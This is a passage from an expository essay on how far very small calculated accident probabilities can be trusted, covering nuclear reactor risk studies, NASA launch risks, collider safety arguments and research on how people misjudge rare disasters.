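Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bounds were "greatly understated". The study claimed to be right within a factor of five, and they thought this too narrow. Their most damaging example was a calculation about control rods, which stop the chain reaction. The study needed the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail, and a single rod had a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. If the rods failed independently, the answer was one in a trillion. If one failure in a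 hundred disabled all the rods, it was one in a million. Rasmussen's team treated these as a lower and an upper bound and took the square root of their product:

√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

This gave one in a billion. An ordinary average of the same two bounds would have given about one in a million. The committee wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". The lower bound was absurd because it assumed there would be no common-cause failures, yet it lowered the estimate by a factor of a thousand.

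The NRC's staff had meanwhile found a better method for shutdown systems as a whole. In 659 reactor-years of operation, one test, in Germany, was known to have found the whole system out of order. With monthly tests, such a fault would last about two weeks before being noticed. These figures give a chance of about 6 in 100,000 that a shutdown system fails when needed, four to five times the study's estimate.

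Some of the study's errors made reactors look more dangerous than they were. For example, the study did not account for operators improvising during an accident, as they had at Browns Ferry. But the committee also doubted the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. It found the calculations so hard to follow that outsiders could barely check them.

In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's executive summary and told its staff not to use the study's absolute risk figures uncritically. The NRC's one-page history, also titled *The Reactor Safety Study*, quotes an NRC official who later recalled "a chilling effect on the staff".

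The nuclear industry disputed the charge about the error bounds. *WASH-1400* (1981), a journal article, reported that the Electric Power Research Institute had concluded the bounds were "perhaps understated" but not necessarily by much. The article compared the predictions with operating experience and found that the middle estimate for a core melt could be too low by at most a factor of four. This is a fair reply about the total, but it does not answer the committee's objections to particular calculations, because an overestimate in one can hide an underestimate in another. Part of the comparison also relied on US Navy reactors, and Lewis and colleagues had questioned how much these could show about commercial ones.

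### What Three Mile Island changed

Two months after the NRC's retreat, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of cooling water. An unauthorised maintenance procedure prevented the backup pumps from helping. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and stuck open, but the control panel indicated that it had closed. The operators misread what was happening and shut down pumps that the reactor needed, and part of the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation reached the public.

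WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and operator error as important routes to a meltdown, and had predicted that the containment would keep in most of the radioactivity. But it had not described the accident at Three Mile Island, where the damaged reactor came from a different manufacturer than the ones in the study. None of the study's paths had operators misreading an instrument and turning off needed pumps as a result. A single accident is also weak evidence of whether the study had the frequency right.

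The Three Mile Island accident restored the standing of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The commissions that investigated the accident called for more use of risk assessment, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) paid for new studies of fires, earthquakes and human error. By 1982 its chairman, Nunzio Palladino, described PRA as important to licensing, to the design of new reactors and to decisions about what to inspect. A warning about small leaks and human error had been available since 1974, and six months before the accident the Lewis committee complained that the NRC's researchers and regulators were still not giving them enough attention.

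### Failures missing from the tree

A fault tree can give a probability only for failures that someone has included in it. A large plant has perhaps billions of possible paths from a first fault to a final outcome, so analysts must choose which ones to work out. Lewis and colleagues accepted that no tree could be mathematically complete, but they cared whether the missing paths would as much as double the total risk.

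The members disagreed about how much risk the study had missed. Some reasoned that several hundred reactor-years had revealed almost no important accident path missing from the study, so the missing paths might raise the risk by a small multiple but not by a factor of ten. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply the method to a plant well enough to show that a core melt was much rarer than experience alone could prove.

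Robert Budnitz, who sat on the committee, said in 2015 that the study had not missed any important accident sequence. That seems too generous unless he meant only the conditions the study examined, because Rasmussen's team had considered reactors only at full power. Around 1990, a French study found that the frequency of core damage in a reactor that was shut down or running at low power could sometimes be comparable to that at full power. Engineers had overlooked this danger for years because a reactor seems safe when it is shut down.

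People who read a fault tree are unlikely to notice what is missing from it. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested this with a tree showing why a car might fail to start. Their versions had between four and eight main branches and differed in how much they left out, how much detail they gave and how they grouped the causes. Anyone who noticed a missing branch should have concluded that more of the possible causes lay outside the diagram, but the main finding was that people were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". Adding detail made little difference to their judgements, while splitting one branch into two made that cause seem more important.

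The result suggests that reviewers may miss gaps in a finished tree, although a car that will not start is a familiar problem, and people who know a system well might do better. It is probably safer to have a second team draw its own tree before seeing the original. The result also casts doubt on the "other" category that Kaplan and Garrick added for unforeseen failures, since people who do not notice a gap will tend to give it too small a probability.

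### What regulators use the method for

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is most useful to regulators for ranking a plant's weaknesses and comparing ways to fix them. In 1988 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to require plants to withstand a complete loss of alternating current for a set time, because PRAs had shown how much of the risk came from such blackouts. It also relaxed some rules on explosive gases after PRAs showed that the required equipment would not help in the accidents that mattered most. When a plant reports an incident, the NRC calculates how likely it was to end in core damage and generally sends a larger inspection team if the probability was high.

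A comparison between two designs can be reliable even when the estimated failure rates are not. Suppose the owner of the imaginary plant can either add a third identical pump or replace one of the two with a different make, which shares a tenth as many causes of failure with the remaining pump as an identical one would. The table shows how many times in 100,000 demands all the backup pumps would fail together.

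| Failures with a shared cause | Two identical pumps | Three identical pumps | Two different makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 5.1 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 20.1 | 20.0 | 2.1 |

The owner may have no idea which row is right, and the risk with the present pumps varies almost twentyfold between rows. But in every row, replacing a pump is five to ten times better than adding one.

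Siu and colleagues nonetheless argue that the numbers matter as well as the ranking. Some licensing decisions compare a plant's calculated core damage frequency with a numerical guideline, and a regulator needs numbers to compare the risk of a pump failure with that of an earthquake. The NRC therefore uses PRA alongside older rules, such as safety margins and several layers of defence, and does not base decisions on the calculated risk alone.

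Even a ranking can be wrong if the tree omits a failure that affects one option more than the other. Two makes of pump need two sets of spare parts and two maintenance procedures, and mechanics may confuse them. If the analyst leaves that mistake out of the tree, the table will overstate the benefit of using a second make.

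## How far can a very small calculated probability be trusted?

Nuclear reactor manufacturers and operators publish very small accident probabilities. Areva, a French manufacturer, put the core damage frequency of its EPR design at about one in 1.4 million per year. Westinghouse claimed one in 2 million for its AP1000, and the Indian operator of two Russian-designed VVER reactors claimed one in 10 million. These figures come from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, Raju (2014) compared them with the accidents that had happened.

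### Eight accidents in 15,000 reactor-years

By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had accumulated 15,247 years of operation. Raju counted eight accidents in which a significant amount of fuel melted: two at Saint-Laurent in France, one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany, and three at Fukushima in Japan after the 2011 tsunami. That is one accident in about 1,900 reactor-years. If all those reactors had been as safe as Areva says its EPR reactor is, the expected number of accidents would have been about 0.01.

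Raju then calculated how likely it was that the true rate was as low as the manufacturers claimed. He assumed that accidents were independent and that every reactor had the same constant accident rate, λ. The number of accidents *n* in *T* reactor-years then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events:

P(n | λ) = (λT)ⁿ e^(−λT) / n!

He started by treating every value of λ as equally likely and updated on the eight accidents. For a very low claimed rate λ₀, the probability that the true rate is no higher than λ₀ is then roughly

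(λ₀T)ⁿ⁺¹ / (n + 1)!

For the EPR, λ₀T is 0.0108 and n is 8, which gives 5 × 10⁻²⁴. Counting the three Fukushima meltdowns as one accident, because one tsunami caused them all, raises this only to 3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

None of the eight accidents happened in an EPR, and newer reactors may be safer. Raju allowed for this by assuming that the accident rate fell steadily as the industry gained experience, by up to a factor of 50 over the whole record. Even then, the probability that Areva's figure was right was no more than about one in 100 billion.

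This result depends largely on the model's assumption that the rate fell at most fifty-fold. A fall that large would have left the rate about 12 times below the average for the whole record, but Areva's figure is about 700 times below that average. Raju's model therefore almost rules out Areva's figure by assumption. It shows convincingly that past reactors were much less safe than the EPR is supposed to be, but it cannot show how much safer a new design is.

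Raju also mentions a case where the prediction and the record concern the same machine, Boeing's 787 airliner. Boeing estimated that the plane's lithium-ion batteries would vent smoke once in 10 million flight-hours, but this happened twice in the first 52,000. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more such events in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000, so it is much more likely that the estimate was wrong.

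Raju also cites a dispute over liability. Indian law capped compensation for a nuclear accident at about 25 billion rupees. If a reactor has one accident in 10 million years, insuring it for that amount should cost about 2,500 rupees a year, which is negligible beside the value of its electricity. Foreign suppliers still refused to accept even part of the liability, and Raju infers that the industry does not believe its own figures. That is possible, but a supplier might also fear that a future government would ignore the cap, since some estimates of the damage at Fukushima are as high as $200 billion.

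### The regulator's reply

Siu and colleagues, writing for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), responded to several similar comparisons that other researchers published after Fukushima. They objected that dividing the number of accidents by reactor-years treats all plants as interchangeable. Plants differ in their cooling systems, number of backup generators and exposure to floods and earthquakes, and many have changed since Three Mile Island. Even among American boiling-water reactors, calculated core damage frequencies differ by a factor of about twenty.

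The two sides' figures are for different groups of reactors:

| Source of the estimate | Core damage frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| World record, eight accidents (Raju) | 1 in 1,900 |
| World record, Fukushima counted once (Raju) | 1 in 2,500 |
| US record, one accident in 3,840 reactor-years (Siu and colleagues) | About 1 in 3,300, with a 90% range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250 |
| PRAs of operating US plants (Siu and colleagues) | 1 in 20,000 on average, from 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
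| Manufacturers' PRAs of new designs (quoted by Raju) | 1 in 1.4 million to 1 in 10 million |

The American record is consistent with the American PRAs. If the true rate were one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years would be about 17%, and one occurred. But the record is too short to confirm the PRAs, because a rate more than ten times higher would fit it equally well.

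The worldwide accident record is harder to reconcile with the American PRAs. At their average rate, the chance of six or more separate accidents worldwide was only about 1 in 7,000. The world's reactors have therefore almost certainly been more dangerous, on average, than American plants are now according to these PRAs. Siu and colleagues would attribute this to differences between plants. That explanation is plausible for Chernobyl but less reassuring for Fukushima, whose reactors belonged to a broad type that American utilities also operate. The count also depends on the definition of core damage. One of the Saint-Laurent accidents melted only 50 kg of fuel, while the NRC's definition requires enough damage to threaten public health if the radioactive material escaped.

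Siu and colleagues also argue that PRAs do not predict the future. They compare them to the odds for a pair of dice, since a gambler can know that seven is the most likely total without knowing what the next throw will be. This is a good reply to the complaint that a PRA failed to foresee a particular accident. It works less well as a defence of the total accident frequency a PRA calculates, because regulators compare that number with a limit. The NRC's goal for core damage in new plants is below one in 10,000 per year, and India's licensing guidelines suggest one in 100,000. If a PRA underestimates the frequency, a plant that should fail can pass. The NRC's stronger defence is that it uses PRA to inform its decisions but does not rely on it alone.

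Parts of the calculation have held up well. The NRC compared the failure rates that PRAs assumed for individual components with operating records and found them generally consistent. It found the same for four of the five types of safety system it checked, and had too little data to judge the fifth. Early PRAs relied on expert judgement for the frequencies of initiating events, and these estimates turned out to be too high. If the total probabilities are badly wrong, shared failures and missing scenarios are likelier causes.

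Published error ranges for very small probabilities mostly leave out the chance that the model is wrong or that nobody thought of the accident. In American studies from the 1980s, the top of the 90% range was typically at least ten times the bottom, even though the ranges generally covered only uncertainty about the inputs.

The gap may be wider for the most expensive accidents. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, compared calculated losses with a database of 99 nuclear events from 1952 to 2009. They found the calculations underestimated the frequency of events costing more than $1 billion by a factor of about 100. Their database pooled different kinds of nuclear facility, so the NRC's objection applies to it too.

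### Why new machines fail more often than their models

In the NASA-funded study *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett tried to measure how much risk a probabilistic risk assessment leaves out. A risk is *unknown* if nobody has thought of it, and *underappreciated* if engineers know about it but think it much less likely or less serious than it is. Both Space Shuttle losses came from underappreciated risks. Engineers knew before *Challenger* was lost in 1986 that cold could make the rubber seals in its boosters fail, and before *Columbia* was lost in 2003 that foam falling from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter.

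Testing parts separately tends to miss dangers that arise when one part acts on another. In the *Columbia* accident, foam from the tank punctured the wing, and hot gas entered through the hole during re-entry. Tests of the complete vehicle in flight conditions might reveal such interactions, but they cost too much to repeat often enough to show that the risk is low.

After the *Columbia* accident, NASA analysts used a new probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate the risk at each earlier launch. For the first flight, in 1981, they calculated a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew. A consultancy's 1982 estimate was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Benjamin and colleagues then estimated what a detailed PRA would have shown without the knowledge gained from the two accidents. Just before *Challenger*'s last flight, the real risk was about five times what such a PRA would have shown. The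 factor of five is only a rough guide because it depends on hindsight and on one author's adjustments to the model.

Other rockets show a similar pattern. Launchers introduced between 1957 and 1999 failed on 28% of their first five launches, compared with 7% of all launches. Engineers fixed the cause of each failure as it appeared, and the risk typically halved after about 40 flights. The American Delta rocket started with almost none of this hidden risk, because its designers had adapted an earlier rocket, Thor, whose failures had already exposed many faults. The Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, developed under extreme time pressure, started with the most.

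Fixes and design changes can also introduce new risks. When NASA complied with a government directive to stop using Freon to apply the Shuttle's foam, more debris struck the orbiter, and the estimated risk of losing the crew rose by about 80%.

Benjamin and colleagues propose a safety margin for risks that the PRA has missed or underrated. Its size depends on the technology and on how the organisation works:

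| Missed risk as a multiple of calculated risk | Kind of system | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses, with a risk that has levelled off | Mature launchers |
| About 1 | New, but with familiar technology and little time pressure | Delta |
| About 2 | New, with moderate time pressure, and cost and schedule at least as important as safety | Atlas |
| About 4 | New and complex, with significant time pressure, and cost or schedule at least as important as safety | Space Shuttle |
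| Up to 9 | New, with extreme time pressure and schedule or cost well ahead of safety | Soyuz and Molniya |

If the risk left out of a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is four times the risk it calculates, the total risk is five times the calculated one. If NASA will accept at most a 1 in 100 chance of losing a crew, the PRA for a vehicle with that much omitted risk would have to show no more than 1 in 500.

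Multiplying the calculated risk by five is a sensible correction for rockets, whose calculated risks are often around 1 in 100, but it does little for a calculated risk of 1 in a billion. The method assumes that missed risks rise and fall with calculated ones. Benjamin and colleagues justify this on the grounds that repairs after an accident often protect against other dangers too. But a designer can also lower the calculated risk without reducing the missed ones, for example by adding a backup pump, which does not reduce the risk of a fire that the analyst left out.

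### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add the chance of error to the calculated risk instead of multiplying by a margin. They point out that when a safety report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, this is the probability of disaster only if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the argument being sound. The full probability is

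P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X given A. The report supplies only P(X | A), so the reader has to estimate the rest.

Suppose the argument looks very solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. Suppose also that even if it is flawed, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

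The risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported one in a billion. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so refining the report's calculation to one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

The formula also applies to claims that a disaster is impossible. Raju mentions that a former head of India's Atomic Energy Commission put the chance of a nuclear accident in the country at "1-in-infinity". This estimate sets P(X | A) to zero but doesn't change the second term.

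The formula also helps a regulator judge the EPR. Suppose the regulator is 90% confident in Areva's analysis and thinks that, if the analysis is wrong, the EPR will be only as safe as the average reactor so far. The expected core damage frequency is then about one in 19,000 per year, more than 70 times Areva's figure. The formula limits Raju's conclusion too. His figure of 5 × 10⁻²⁴ holds only if old reactors are a fair guide to new ones, and the chance that they are not is far greater than 5 × 10⁻²⁴. Raju warns against treating his figures as precise bounds.

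Ord and colleagues argue that when a reported probability is extremely low, a flawed report is more likely to have understated the danger than overstated it, because almost any other value is higher. Correcting an error could lower a probability of one in a billion by at most one in a billion, but could raise it by far more. The same reasoning would lower a reported probability of 99.9999999%. It has less force for moderate probabilities, where an error could easily go in either direction. The Reactor Safety Study of the 1970s, for instance, contained some mistakes that overstated the risk and others that understated it.

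### Theory, model and calculation

To help readers estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into three parts. The *theory* is the general background knowledge, such as the law of gravity. The *model* applies the theory to a particular case, for example by choosing which planets to include when predicting an asteroid's path. The *calculation* gets a number out of the model. If T, M and C mean that the theory is adequate, the model is adequate and the calculation is correct, and mistakes in calculation are independent of the other two, then

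P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

With a 99.9% chance of success at each stage, the whole argument has about a 0.3% chance of a flaw.

In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years from its temperature and rate of heat loss. His theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which produces heat inside the Earth.

An inadequate model caused a disaster at the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954. The bomb's designers understood the relevant physics but left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. They expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Probabilistic risk assessments of reactors may contain a subtler modelling error. Analysts commonly assume that the proportion of initiating events that lead to core damage equals the long-run probability that the plant's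 protections are unavailable. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) argues that this assumption makes the calculated frequency of core damage too low.

A calculation error destroyed NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, when one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones.

There are no reliable statistics on how often risk assessments contain such errors, so Ord and colleagues use evidence from elsewhere:

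- Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them.
- In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.
- Audits of spreadsheets in practical use found errors in about 88%.
- Journals in a large biomedical database retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers, but a statistical model suggests the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.

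"Probing the Improbable" concludes that 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in a simple calculation, and that the chance of a serious flaw in a whole paper is probably higher. Its evidence, all from 2008 or earlier, is only loosely relevant to a physics safety report. Most of the errors found in the two journals it discusses were in rounding or copying, and many of these would not change a paper's conclusion. On the other hand, retraction counts leave out flaws that nobody has noticed. The 1 in 1,000 figure is a guess, but a chance of error as low as one in a billion would be much harder to defend.

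### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

Particle colliders accelerate particles to nearly the speed of light and smash them together. Critics raised three fears about two large colliders before they started up, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. A collision might shift space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light. It might create a *strangelet*, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Or it might make a black hole that would swallow the planet.

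Physicists replied that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, cause similar and often more violent collisions all the time, yet the Moon and stars are still there. This evidence is incomplete because a strangelet from a cosmic ray would usually fly off at high speed, while a collider might make a slow one that stayed. An analysis for RHIC therefore considered strangelets that form in open space and later end up inside new stars. Dangerous ones would make those stars explode, so the observed number of exploding stars limits the risk. The analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

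Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in that argument. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument has about a 0.3% chance of containing one. RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the safety case had left out the anthropic shadow, the possible bias that arises because only survivors can examine the historical record. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year. The experts had missed this problem, but correcting for it revealed no new danger. If critics of the anthropic shadow are right, the omission was also less serious than Ord and colleagues suggest.

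For the LHC, Ord and colleagues worked out how small the chance of error would need to be. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the error term would have to satisfy

P(X | not A) × P(not A) ≤ 1,000 / 6.5 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

In "Probing the Improbable", Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined the argument that the Large Hadron Collider was safe. Even if there was only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the argument was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 0.15% for the risk to be acceptable. They thought it overly bold to assume such a low value without a substantive argument, and wanted more analysis before the collider went ahead.

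This is the weakest part of the paper's case. In its opening example, the chance of disaster given a flaw is 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%, which would pass because it is below 0.15%. The paper calls the example an illustration but does not show that the LHC deserved a higher figure. A reader who learns of a mistake in a proof of safety should return to what they believed before seeing the proof, because the mistake is not evidence of danger. For the LHC, that earlier belief depends on how seriously they took some speculative physics. A physicist who already thought dangerous black holes almost impossible could reasonably put the figure far below 0.15%. The formula does show that the disagreement is mainly about the chance of disaster given a flaw, which the safety reports did not estimate.

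The LHC has since run for years without causing a catastrophe, but such a short record provides almost no evidence about a risk of one in a million.

### Can any argument be good enough?

Ord and colleagues argue that a safety report can be sufficient even though every argument in it might be flawed. Independent arguments can make the chance of error small enough, though never zero. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

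Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano used this approach in a safety analysis of black holes at the LHC, with each argument covering cases in which the earlier ones fail. They first argued that several physical theories predict that tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once. If that were wrong, black holes made by a collider could be dangerous while those made by cosmic rays were harmless, but only if they shed their electric charge quickly. Physics that prevented evaporation would probably prevent that too. If both arguments failed, either the black holes would take longer than Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

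Such arguments are rarely fully independent, because they may share a theory, a set of measurements or a team of authors. As with the two backup pumps, if 5% of the flaws in each argument would also undermine the other, the chance that both fail is about 1 in 20,000 instead of one in a million. A second argument is therefore worth more if it comes from a different field or team.

Critics also worry that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two risks cancel out. They also don't reject all small probabilities. Lottery operators, for example, can rely on odds far below one in a million because they know how the draw works.

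Ord and colleagues acknowledge that their paper might be wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is, and that a reported risk of one in a billion can then be taken at face value. If the other 10% is the chance that the risk is one in a million, the overall estimate is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure.

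## Why do people dismiss unlikely disasters, and when do they overrate them?

Disaster sociologists noticed early on that people tend to disbelieve warnings. When a flood hit Denver, Colorado, on 16 June 1965, about 3,700 families left their homes. Drabek and Boggs (1968), in *Families in Disaster*, interviewed a random sample of 278 of them. Although these families eventually left, they first reacted with marked disbelief, whoever had warned them.

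McLuckie (1973), in *The Warning System*, a report for the US National Weather Service, used the term "normalcy bias" for the way people seize on anything vague in a warning that lets them go on believing they are safe. McLuckie based the idea on case histories, earlier research and interviews with Weather Service staff, not on an experiment. The term later spread to Japan, where Osanai (2014), in *正常化の偏見と防災情報の有効性*, compares the bias to finding last season's clothes tight and deciding they shrank in the wash.

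### What people do when a warning comes

People who disbelieve a warning usually look for more information. *The social psychology of public response to warnings* (Mileti and Peek, 2000) reviewed decades of research for nuclear emergency planners. People have to hear a warning, understand it, believe it and decide that it applies to them before they choose what to do and do it. They rarely act on the first message, and instead ring relatives, turn on the radio and look at what the neighbours are doing.

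People seldom check disaster warnings with the authorities. In one flood study cited in *The Family and Community Context of Individual Reactions to Disaster* (Dynes and Quarantelli, 1973), only 9% of households tried to do so. Families tended to do what their neighbours did, whether that was leaving or staying.

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone who is in denial. Before Hurricane Carla in 1961, more than half a million people left the coasts of Texas and Louisiana, but 55% of the population stayed in their own areas despite four days of warning. McLuckie still calls Carla perhaps the classic case of an effective response. Dynes and Quarantelli note that people who stay behind in a disaster are often boarding up houses, building levees or carrying shop stock upstairs.

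People can also react more strongly than officials want. At Three Mile Island in 1979, more than ten times as many people left as the authorities had advised to leave. Of those who left, 83% gave confusing and conflicting information as a reason, although on McLuckie's account confusing information would have kept them at home.

### One bias or a label for several?

After a landslide killed 75 people in Hiroshima Prefecture, Japan, in 2014, the prefecture invested heavily in disaster education. According to *Can nudges save lives?*, the share of residents who had checked their shelters and evacuation routes rose from 13.2% in 2015 to 57.2% in 2018, but only 0.74% of people evacuated when heavy rain came in 2018. Osanai gives a similar evacuation rate of 1% to 2% for landslide warnings over about five years, but notes that normalcy bias is only one of the possible explanations.

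People who stay at home after a warning may not believe it, or they may believe it but think their own house is safe, fear a flooded road at night more than the hillside, or be waiting for the neighbours. All of them count as non-evacuees, but each reason for staying would need different persuasion.

Yamori (2009), in *Revisiting the concept of normalcy bias*, argues that the bias is not strong when people face an alert, but takes shape afterwards as people try to make sense of what happened. There is a good statistical reason to take this seriously. Suppose a family stays at home through ten warnings and only the tenth is followed by a disaster. Investigators arrive only after the tenth, when staying looks like a failure of judgement, even though the family behaved the same way each time. Yamori's argument is theoretical, though, and does not rule out that some people misread warnings.

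Fire safety research has a similar problem. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited* found that very few studies of how people perceive risk during an evacuation are explicitly based on a specific theory. "Normalcy bias" therefore seems most useful for describing delay, and doesn't explain why a particular person delayed.

### From evacuees to planners

The closest evidence about officials comes from an interview study, *Explain the challenges of evacuation in floods*. Most managers said they had found extensive damage inconceivable because there had been no severe flood before. Most offices did not evacuate, and staff put a few sandbags on the damaged edges of a dam. The managers thought residents who saw this might have concluded there was no serious danger. However, the managers were describing decisions they made during a flood rather than years ahead of one.

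Planners working years ahead have time to check their calculations and don't have to interpret a siren. People still prepare poorly in that situation, but perhaps for different reasons. McLuckie quotes the sociologist Charles Fritz, who reported that fewer than 10% of people build shelters or make other realistic preparations when the decision is left to them. Fritz explained this by saying that such preparations compete with earning a living, bring no immediate reward and can't be tested. Someone could therefore judge the danger accurately and still not prepare for it.

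Officials also know that false alarms are costly. McLuckie found that the expense of putting an area on alert and the uncertainty of forecasts had made officials dangerously slow to issue warnings in several disasters. A company's planner may have a further motive, since a low estimate of the danger saves the company money. Reactor manufacturers spent years denying that a failed shutdown was credible, and their commercial interest is enough to explain this without normalcy bias.

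The habit of looking to others probably carries over from evacuations to planning, because planners can see what competitors are doing, just as householders can see what their neighbors are doing. For other behavior, experiments on people who are calm and have time to think are a better guide to planners than studies of evacuations.

### Events that come easily to mind

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. They played volunteers recordings of 39 names, either 19 famous women and 20 less famous men or 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. People asked to write down the names remembered an average of 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the others. Of another 99 people asked whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

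People who judge a danger by the examples they can recall will tend to underrate a disaster that has never happened and overrate one that has just happened. Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, found this pattern in American flood insurance. The number of households with a policy jumped in the year after a flood, then fell steadily back to its earlier level. In communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with flooded ones, the number rose about a third as much. One flood seldom changes the long-run danger by much, so many of these households were probably insuring too little before the flood or too much after it.

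### Unrealistic optimism

Weinstein (1980), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, asked 258 American college students to compare their own chances of 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they rated their chance of a heart attack before age 40 as 38% lower than their classmates', and their chance of a drinking problem as 58% lower. They were more optimistic about misfortunes they thought people could control.

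If students accurately rate how far their own risk is above or below the class average, their answers should average zero. A negative average is therefore read as optimism, but this measure has a weakness, which Harris and Hahn (2011) examined in *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events*. It is easiest to see with a rare event. Suppose nine students each have a 1% chance of some illness and a tenth has a 50% chance. The average is 5.9%, so nine of the ten are right to say that they are below it. The tenth student's risk is more than eight times the average, but if the highest available answer is five times the average, the group's answers will average -35%, and the students will look optimistic even though all ten judged their risk accurately.

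This probably explains some of Weinstein's result, but not all of it. In a second study, he had students list the factors that affected their own chances and gave these lists to another group to read. The second group became less optimistic but remained somewhat so. Apparently the readers had not thought much about the precautions other people take.

Weinstein's students compared themselves with others, which is different from underrating a danger altogether. The head of an engineering firm could think an accident somewhere in the industry is quite likely and still believe it will happen at a competitor. If all five firms in an industry believe they are the least likely to cause the accident, at least four are wrong, and each may leave the precautions to the others.

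### Why a short experience misleads

A planner can learn about a risk by reading a figure in a report or by running a plant for years. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev, 2004) compared these two ways of learning in an experiment with 100 students. In one problem, students chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Half the students read these odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen and could press each as often as they liked to see its outcomes before making one choice that counted.

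Of the students who had read the odds, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had tried the buttons. The gamble was slightly worse, since a 10% chance of losing 32 points is an average loss of 3.2 points.

The main reason is that the students stopped too soon. They typically pressed the buttons about 15 times, or seven or eight times per button. With that many tries, the chance of never seeing a loss that occurs 10% of the time is between 43% and 48%.

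The effect is stronger for rarer events. Imagine a bag with one red ball and 99 white ones. A thousand people each draw a ball 20 times, putting it back every time. The chance of missing the red ball in all 20 draws is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

so the results will look roughly like this:

| Red balls seen in 20 draws | Number of people | Frequency they would report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 818 | 0% |
| One | 165 | 5% |
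| Two or more | 17 | 10% or more |

The thousand people's reports average 1%, which is correct, but hardly any individual report is. Suppose drawing a red ball costs $1,000 and an insurer offers cover for $5 a draw, half the expected loss of $10. The 818 people who have seen only white balls will turn the cover down, while the other 182 would pay at least $50 for it. Most managers of plants with a 1% annual chance of disaster would likewise see no disaster in twenty years.

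Later research supports this explanation. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined studies covering more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. It found a robust gap between the choices people made after reading the odds and those they made after experiencing outcomes. Small samples were the largest cause. Some of the gap remained even when people had seen the rare event as often as its true probability implied, so sampling doesn't fully explain it.

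Plant managers usually have both a written estimate and their own experience. Lejarraga and Gonzalez (2011), in *Effects of feedback and complexity on repeated decisions from description*, gave people the odds and also let them see the result of each choice. These people ended up choosing much like others who had never seen the odds. If managers behave in the same way, an accurate risk report will lose influence with each quiet year. (How organisations respond to accidents that nearly happened is a separate matter.)

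### When people read the odds

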